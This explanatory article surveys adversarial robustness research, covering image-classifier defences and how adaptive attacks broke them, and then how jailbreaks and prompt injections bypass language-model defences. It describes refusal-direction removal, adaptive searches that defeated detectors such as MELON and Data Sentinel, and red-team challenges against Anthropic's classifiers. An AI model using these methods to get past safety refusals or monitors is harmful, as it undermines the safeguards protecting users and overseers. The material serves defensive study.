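The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can count all the features in one. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's output from a small number of features. They expected reconstruction to be harder with more superposition. The autoencoders did better on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained to resist attack. Attacks also activated more features. In the last layer they examined, ordinary pictures activated 126 features on average, and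 pictures altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. But pictures altered in a single step activated only 128, so extra features can't be necessary for every attack.

### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations are compatible. Linearity describes how small changes add up, while fragile patterns help to explain why training leaves a model open to them. Ilyas and colleagues add that robust training discards the fragile patterns, so the model gets less usable information from each picture and needs more pictures. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links fragile patterns to superposition. In an artificial dataset with features labelled in advance as robust or non-robust, training on attacks removed exactly the non-robust ones. The network then had fewer features to represent and needed less superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference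 Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also leaves room for other explanations, presenting superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

The explanations differ in some predictions. If the geometry of the spheres applied to real images, a model could become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. But Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that training on attacks has increased robustness on handwritten digits without reducing ordinary errors.

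Standard adversarial examples transfer between models and can teach a fresh classifier something useful, which would not happen if they were only quirks of individual models. Nakkiran's examples do neither, which is consistent with their being such quirks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures and found that attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from them, as one would expect if different models pick up the same fragile patterns.

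The superposition account predicts that reducing superposition directly, without training on attacks, would make a real network more robust. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this, so their results on ResNet18 show only that robustness affects a proxy for superposition. The fragile-patterns account has the strongest support for now, because the relabelling experiment tested it on real photographs.

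### Why refusals are easy to bypass

A chatbot can already write harmful answers, and safety training teaches it to refuse. An attacker who jailbreaks it is usually trying to get past that refusal, not to make the model misread something. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. This helps explain why GCG can succeed by targeting only the opening of the reply, since the training has much less effect on what follows.

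Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's hidden states. They compute the average hidden state for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then take the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". In many models, removing this direction from the hidden states stops most refusals and leaves other abilities largely intact. This requires access to the model's internals, but it shows how narrow the mechanism behind refusal can be.

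*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) connects this narrowness to the first token of refusals. In a model with about one billion weights, training on that token accounted for the refusal direction. Refusals that started the same way concentrated the behaviour in a few directions, while more varied openings made it harder to remove. This was a case study of one small model, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

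Refusal also involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a different direction for each, with a common core. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model could not do. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds differences between refusals of unsafe requests and refusals due to a lack of knowledge.

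Recognising a harmful request and refusing it also seem to be separate steps. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier 2026 finding that they happen in different layers. If so, an attack could block the refusal even when the model has recognised the request as harmful.

Refusals can weaken without any attacker. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard fine-tuning for a new task can shift a model's hidden states along the directions involved in refusal, which makes the model less safe.

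## Which defences of image classifiers have held?

Most published defences of image classifiers have failed once somebody designed an attack against them, but adversarial training and certified defences have lasted. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself, still offers some protection after years of attempts to break it, although many attacks succeed. Certified defences come with a proof that no change to an image below a certain size can alter its label, but the proof covers only small changes.

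### From distillation to detectors

Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains one network and then trains a second on the probabilities that the first gives to every label. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that it cut the success rate of attacks aiming for a chosen wrong label from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed this to smaller gradients, which distillation had reduced by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

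In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that defensive distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The same month, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that they could make a defended network give 96.4% of digits a wrong label of their choice by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

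Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation by slightly modifying an existing attack. Distillation leaves a network with very large scores, which flatten the slopes of a probability-based loss. Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores before computing the probabilities, and made two other minor changes. Dividing the scores by 20, for example, turns a lead of 20 points into a lead of 1, which makes the slope easy to measure again. The label with the highest score stays the same, so the network's decisions don't change. Distillation had made the adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them.

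Other researchers tried to detect altered pictures and reject them, which seemed easier than labelling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than reported even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five gave no protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

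One of these detectors was a second neural network trained to tell altered digits from natural ones. It was 98% accurate when the attacker ignored it, but attackers could use its gradients too. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an eleventh label, "adversarial", and searched for pictures that got a wrong digit label. They succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for a network with no detector. On colour photographs the detector was poor even without such an attack, because catching 70% of altered pictures meant rejecting 40% of ordinary ones.

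### Hidden gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that gradients computed in the usual way were useless to an attacker. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially, with a 45% success rate.

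The rounding defence for the day-and-night classifier shows why hiding the gradient doesn't remove the weakness. The classifier rounds every brightness to the nearest 0.05 and multiplies each sky pixel by 3:

| Left sky pixel | After rounding | Points added to the "day" score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.65 |

With the rounding, a graph of the score against the pixel value looks like a staircase. Each step is flat, so an attacker who starts at 0.50 and changes the pixel by 0.01 sees no change in the score, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But the score still rises by 0.30 between pixel values of 0.45 and 0.55. That is an average slope of 3, the same as the classifier's slope without the rounding.

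An attacker can recover this slope by comparing points further apart. Athalye and colleagues used another method, which they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the output, but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the step that has no useful gradient. Because rounding barely changes a pixel, the approximation can leave the pixel as it is.

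Flat steps were one of three ways the defences hid their gradients. Some defences altered the picture at random before classifying it, so the slope from one random draw was misleading. An attacker can solve this by averaging over many draws, as with the printed turtle. Others passed the picture through a long chain of computations, each of which could shrink the slope. If each of 100 stages halves the slope, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰. The table shows four of the defences. They were tested on different pictures and with different budgets, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

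| Defence | What hid the gradient | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Brightness coded in steps | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from patches of clean ones | Steps and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long chain of computations | 46% | 9% |

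The paper that introduced random resizing dismissed a stronger attack, covering more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack by averaging over a sample of those choices.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists checks that can reveal a hidden gradient. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single large step, and an attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Allowing larger changes to the image should help the attacker, and with no limit on the change, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. If the results break one of these rules, the attack is probably failing for reasons that have little to do with the model's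 robustness.

### Thirteen more defences

Developers responded to the criticism by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none of the defences published by 2017 had originally been tested this way, but a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. This helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them using only known techniques. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

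Developers often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Others stopped their attacks too soon, or assumed that gradient attacks are always the strongest. Both happened with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence designed to spoil gradients. It keeps the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. Its developers ran attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope of the loss at many nearby points, which smooths out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

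In other cases, the attack's loss was a bad measure of success. One detector added noise to each picture and checked how the classifier's scores moved. It caught standard attacks because their pictures either got suspiciously high confidence or sat so close to the boundary between labels that noise changed the label. Running those attacks for longer wouldn't have helped, since their losses didn't measure whether the scores looked normal. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered picture whose scores matched those of a normal picture from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell from a reported 71.4% to zero.

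The complexity of some defences hid simple faults. One defence, which combined three networks and relied heavily on randomness, mislabelled unaltered digits about 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until it was mislabelled. Another took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm, which in theory returns the original number but made the gradients numerically unstable. An attack that left out this step broke the defence.

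Tramèr and colleagues concluded only that nobody had shown that the ideas behind the thirteen defences worked, not that the ideas were worthless. They also found that no single attack would have beaten all thirteen.

### Adversarial training

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the results of two of the nine defences. Both used adversarial training, and the stronger was the method that Mądry and colleagues had published in 2017. It replaces the usual goal of training, a low average loss on the training pictures, with this one:

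min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x is a training picture, y is its correct label, δ is any change within the budget, and L is the loss. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss.

Suppose a developer has to choose between two sets of weights, and the attacker can only darken or brighten the whole picture:

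| Weights | Loss if darkened | Loss if unchanged | Loss if brightened | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training picks A, which has the lower loss on the unchanged picture, while adversarial training picks B because its worst loss is lower. In this example, gaining robustness means accepting a slightly higher loss on the unchanged picture.

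Developers can't check every possible change on a real network, so they approximate the inner step with projected gradient descent. They attack each picture in a batch using the current weights, adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, and repeat with the next batch.

How well adversarial training works depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but the training had used a weak attack, and Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy to 30%. Mądry's network, which was adversarially trained without thermometer encoding, kept 47% accuracy under the same limit on changes to the image.

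Mądry's results have held up unusually well. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.8% in the original test, which used 20 steps of projected gradient descent, and is 44.04% on the public leaderboard RobustBench, which uses a stronger set of attacks. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures and none of the attacked ones.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than normal training because each weight update requires several attack steps first. With the usual ten attack steps on CIFAR-10, each update takes about nine times as much computation as normal, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

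Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. For 90 of them, Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design. The robust versions were less accurate by an average of 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points, depending on the pictures and the type of attack. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average gap was 8.5 points. The ordinary networks' training may have differed in other ways too. A developer who expects few attacks might reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth the lost accuracy.

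The other main weakness is that the protection mostly covers the kind of change used in training. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. If an attacker changes each by a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, the L2 size of the change is 0.031 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.7. Switching a single number from 0 to 1 has an L2 size of 1, but that change is about 32 times the limit for each number. Training against the first kind of change doesn't include the second. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of change and reports an average gap of 23.5 points between the usual result and the worst case.

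### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of the broken defences had passed tests in which their developers chose the attack and its settings. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to choose. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses, and the third looks for the smallest change to the image that makes the model misclassify it. The fourth is a random search that uses only the model's scores, so hiding the gradient doesn't affect it.

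A model gets credit for a picture only if all four attacks fail on it. This can make the test stricter than any single attack would, even when the attacks are equally strong. If two attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 pictures, and 20 of those pictures are the same, together they fool it on 40.

*RobustBench* (2020), by Croce and other researchers, introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. When attacks can change each pixel of CIFAR-10's small pictures by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the best model labels 73.71% of the pictures correctly, compared with 93.68% when they are unaltered. Bartoldson and colleagues published that model in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026, and Bunzel noted in July that no model on the leaderboard was newer than 2024.

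AutoAttack is still a static test, and it can overrate a defence. MeanSparse, an add-on for models that have already had adversarial training, initially appeared to set new records. The leaderboard also reports what happened when somebody adapted the attack to it:

| Model underneath | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
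| The fourth-ranked model, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| The top-ranked model, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappeared, and accuracy fell slightly below that of the model without the add-on. The last row comes from RobustBench's separate list for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, so MeanSparse isn't first.

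The same caution applies to ImageNet. Bunzel gives the top leaderboard result as 62.12% with a budget of 4/255, but this model also uses MeanSparse, and the figure comes from AutoAttack alone. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0% with the same budget and attack, although Bunzel's leaderboard figures don't include it. Both results use half the budget used for CIFAR-10, so they don't show that large photographs are nearly as easy to defend as small ones.

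### More compute and more data

Wang and colleagues got their result mainly through scale. They trained a model with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web, whereas the largest earlier adversarially trained models had about 200 million weights. Adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, so they used small pictures and a one-step attack for most of it, then full-size pictures and a three-step attack for a short final stage. Accuracy under attack was 11.4 points higher than the previous record.

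Scale also made the model more robust to types of change it hadn't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it only to resist L∞ changes, but compared with earlier models trained the same way, it was about 14 points more accurate under L2 attacks and about 13 points more accurate under L1 attacks (L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes).

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far this can go on CIFAR-10. They trained hundreds of networks on artificial pictures from image generators, varying the size of the network, the number of pictures and their quality, and fitted this formula to the loss:

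loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E does not. Better pictures reduce B and E.

The formula suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, scored about one percentage point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more computation and 300 million artificial pictures to reach 73.71%.

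But the formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human performance this way is estimated to take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

They suspected that some of the remaining errors weren't really errors, so three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best model. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Some had become recognisable pictures of something else, and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer as the network. If people got all the other pictures right, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit. Removing the 727 pictures raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

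Three people from the same laboratory are a very small sample, and nobody had optimised the pictures to fool them in particular. But if the estimate is roughly right, a perfect score on this benchmark is impossible, and the best model is somewhat closer to human performance than its ranking suggests. It is still a long way off, and such a large gap on tiny pictures with ten labels isn't encouraging for larger systems.

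### Certified defences

However good a test is, it can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. A certified defence can, within limits. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The developer makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The answer is then guaranteed not to change for any alteration with an L2 size below

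R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and pB is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It converts 0.9 to 1.28 and 0.1 to −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the classifier must give many of the copies the same labels as before. If an attacker shifts the picture by a distance r, the leading label's position on the bell curve falls by at most r ÷ σ, and the runner-up's rises by at most the same amount. A shift of 0.25 moves each by at most half a standard deviation, which leaves the leading label with at least 78% of the copies and the runner-up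 with at most 22%. At a shift of 0.64 the two could be level at 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

This argument never mentions gradients or any particular attack, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also treats the classifier as a black box, which means that the method works with any network. But the certificate has several limits:

- It applies to one picture at a time, and other pictures have their own values of R.
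- It guarantees that the label will stay the same, which is no help if the label was wrong to begin with.
- It covers the majority vote over noisy copies. The network alone is as easy to fool as before.
- It says nothing about changes larger than R, including many that people hardly notice, such as a slight rotation.
- The developer has to estimate pA and pB from a sample, so there is a small chance, chosen in advance, that the certificate is wrong.

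A radius of 0.64 is also small. If the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, each colour value can shift by only about 0.012, or 3 brightness levels out of 255. The radius would have to be about 1.7 to guarantee the label against every change within the leaderboard's budget of 8 levels.

Adding more noise doesn't always help. Doubling σ would double R if the vote stayed the same, but noisier pictures are harder to recognise. If σ rises to 1 and the vote narrows to 70% against 30%, R falls to 0.52.

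Recent work has therefore concentrated on removing the noise before the picture reaches the classifier. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, do this very well without special training, according to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). However, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that these models estimate the amount of noise incorrectly, which distorts the cleaned picture. Training the classifier to cope with this distortion set new records for certified accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapted the noise removal to each picture and improved both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

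All of these results are for L2 changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are still typically smaller than changes people can't see, and that they take a lot of computation. Certificates against L∞ changes exist, but the models that have them have been less accurate. RobustBench lists a 2020 model, built with a different method, that is provably right on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 pictures with a budget of 8/255. It labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

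## How do language model defences fare against attackers who adapt?

Like early defences for image classifiers, most published defences for language models stopped a fixed set of attacks but failed when someone adapted an attack to them. The broadest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve defences in October 2025. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, whereas the originally reported success rates were mostly close to zero. They presented the results in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

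Two approaches have done better. Anthropic's safety classifiers have made it much harder to find a jailbreak that works on many requests, and systems such as CaMeL limit what an injected instruction can do.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. They used reinforcement learning against four defences, giving an attacker model 32 sessions of five attempts on each task, and also used GCG against one of those four. Against the other eight, they ran a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. More than 500 people also attacked several of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

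The eight defences in the search were tested against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings. The table shows some of the results, as the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Extra instructions | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 2% | 96% |
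| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% |

The last three rows are for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 1% figure for Spotlighting is for Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack already got past Spotlighting in 28% of scenarios.

**Extra instructions.** Spotlighting puts markers in the text so the model can tell trusted instructions from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material so the model doesn't lose track of it. Both emphasise the user's task, which doesn't help if an injected instruction looks like a necessary step in that task. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, uses gradients to find a protective prompt that stops a collection of known attacks. New attacks found with reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time,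 and GCG did so 96% of the time.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are defences that train the model on examples of attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ, which targets prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed or weak set of attacks, unlike the adversarial training that has remained effective for image classifiers, teaches a model to resist little beyond that set.

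**Separate detectors.** A detector scans the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Of the four detectors tested, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, while Google's Model Armor is proprietary. The search used each detector's verdict and confidence score to find injections that got past the detector and also worked on the agent. Carlini and Wagner had done the same with image detectors in 2017. Many of the injections read like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

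Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it, so the system rejects the text. An adaptive attack passed this check every time because it changed how the main model interpreted its task without stopping the detector from repeating the key.

MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about how the defence worked. With a full description of the defence, the search found injections that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

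### Lost usefulness and the limits of the test

Some of these defences also stopped agents from doing their ordinary work, as the next table shows for two models. "Tasks" is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the agent completed, and "attacks" is the share of scenarios in which the adaptive search succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks | GPT-5 Mini: tasks | GPT-5 Mini: attacks |
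|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 72% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 76% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 95% | 75% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 77% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 61% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 89% | 66% | 71% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 42% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 54% | 49% |

PIGuard gave Gemini the most protection, but it nearly halved the number of tasks that the agent completed. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. Under the adaptive search, Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini, though they didn't run one.

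The evaluation tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so it assumed an attacker with ample computing power. The searches needed little of it. In successful searches against a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to the first success was between 14 and 46, depending on the defence. For GPT-5 Mini, it was between 38 and 110.

The comparison is limited because the benchmarks differ and most defences were tested against only one automated attack. A low rate may mean that a different attack would have worked better. The rates also don't show how many attempts failed. On one task in the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it. On GPT-5, MELON made no consistent difference.

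### What attackers gain from later rounds

Newer models resist an attacker's first attempt much better than they resist later attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) had three models attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or deciding whether to accept a research paper. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the earlier ones. The defender began each round with no memory of them, as a chatbot does in a new conversation. Each model defended in 315 battles.

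| Defender | Attacker wins in the first round | Attacker wins within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The abstract that Jain and colleagues published with the conference programme gives slightly higher rates for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Extra attempts alone could produce a rise like this, so Jain and colleagues repeated three scenarios with the earlier rounds hidden from the attacker. The attacker won none of 36 battles, compared with 13 of 36 when it could see the earlier rounds, so in these scenarios it was learning from its failures.

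The averages cover scenarios with very different results. In a follow-up, Opus as the attacker extracted the password from another copy of Opus in 38 of 60 battles and from Gemini in only 12. Forged claims of authority worked against Gemini in 47 of 60 battles and against Opus in none. A defence can also work in one scenario and fail in another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling defenders to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Attackers' wins in the paper-review scenario fell from 13 of 45 to zero, but password leaks stayed at 18 of 45. These were simulated tasks in which the defenders had no tools, so the rates don't show how often an attacker could make a working agent do real damage.

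Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested whether several layers of defence hold up better than one. Their system combines Spotlighting with a reminder of the model's safety obligations, then has the same model check its reply in a separate context before releasing it. They compared a fixed set of jailbreaks with an attacker model that had ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests:

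| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B: fixed | Qwen2.5-7B: ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B: fixed | Llama-3.1-8B: ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rates throughout, though on Llama its lead over the reminder under adaptive attack could be due to chance. The fixed test was also misleading about the simpler defences. On Llama, Spotlighting and the reminder performed about the same in that test, but the adaptive attacker beat Spotlighting nearly twice as often as the reminder.

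In this test, the extra attempts mattered more than what the attacker learned from the replies. An attacker that could read Qwen's replies beat the layered defence on 48 of 100 sampled requests, and one that could not still beat it on 41. Chance plays a large part with a model this small. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack with a different random seed, the outcome changed for about a quarter of the requests. That may explain why the result differs from Jain and colleagues' result for much stronger models.

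Most of the layered defence's advantage came from checking the reply. An attacker can keep rewording a request until the model disregards its extra instructions, but the check runs in a separate context without the attacker's text. The defence also increased refusals of harmless requests, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. These test requests were written to look harmful, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary use.

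### Agents that browse the web

Adapting an attack adds little when the fixed version already works. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents on web pages with pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices but led to a malicious download, sign-in form or permission request. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise a page. It succeeded in about 92% of runs on average, both against agents that see only screenshots and against agents that also read the page's code.

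However, the fixed pages had already succeeded in about 90% of runs with no defence, and most of the defences barely reduced that rate. Three of the detectors never raised an alarm. Adaptation had the clearest effect on SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots. For agents that also read the page's code, the attack success rate against SnapGuard rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. Nearly all of its alarms on the fixed pages had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, which is a weak sign of whether a pop-up is malicious.

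Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. It blocked every attack but also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other. The success rates they give for the original detector match those from the fixed pages, so the retrained detector's perfect score was probably measured on fixed pages too. All the agents in the main test ran on one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a stronger model might ignore more of the pop-ups without a detector.

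### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that a defence can withstand prolonged attack comes from Anthropic's safety classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic trains them. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is allowed. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Claude then generates many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and replies, which the developers translate into other languages and rewrite in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier learns from these examples to screen what users write, and another learns to screen the model's replies as it produces them.

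Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

This was a static test, although some of the prompts targeted classifiers specifically. An earlier prototype had faced people who could adapt. In a two-month programme with rewards of up to $15,000, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so its success doesn't fully carry over to the version with the lower refusal rate.

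Anthropic tested that version in a public challenge in February 2025. Over seven days, 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one had done so with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack, to tell them when an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, but in normal service it could have updated them after the first success.

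### Every jailbreak or only universal ones

A rate of 4.4% on 10,000 prompts means that 440 still worked. Anthropic's narrower aim is to block universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. Somebody trying to build a weapon would need many answers. If a project requires eight answers and each new jailbreak takes 30 hours to find, an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for every question will spend 240 hours, instead of the 30 needed to find a universal one. Blocking universal jailbreaks can therefore make misuse much slower even if individual attacks keep getting through. It is much less useful where a single success is enough to cause harm, as when an injected instruction makes an agent leak a password.

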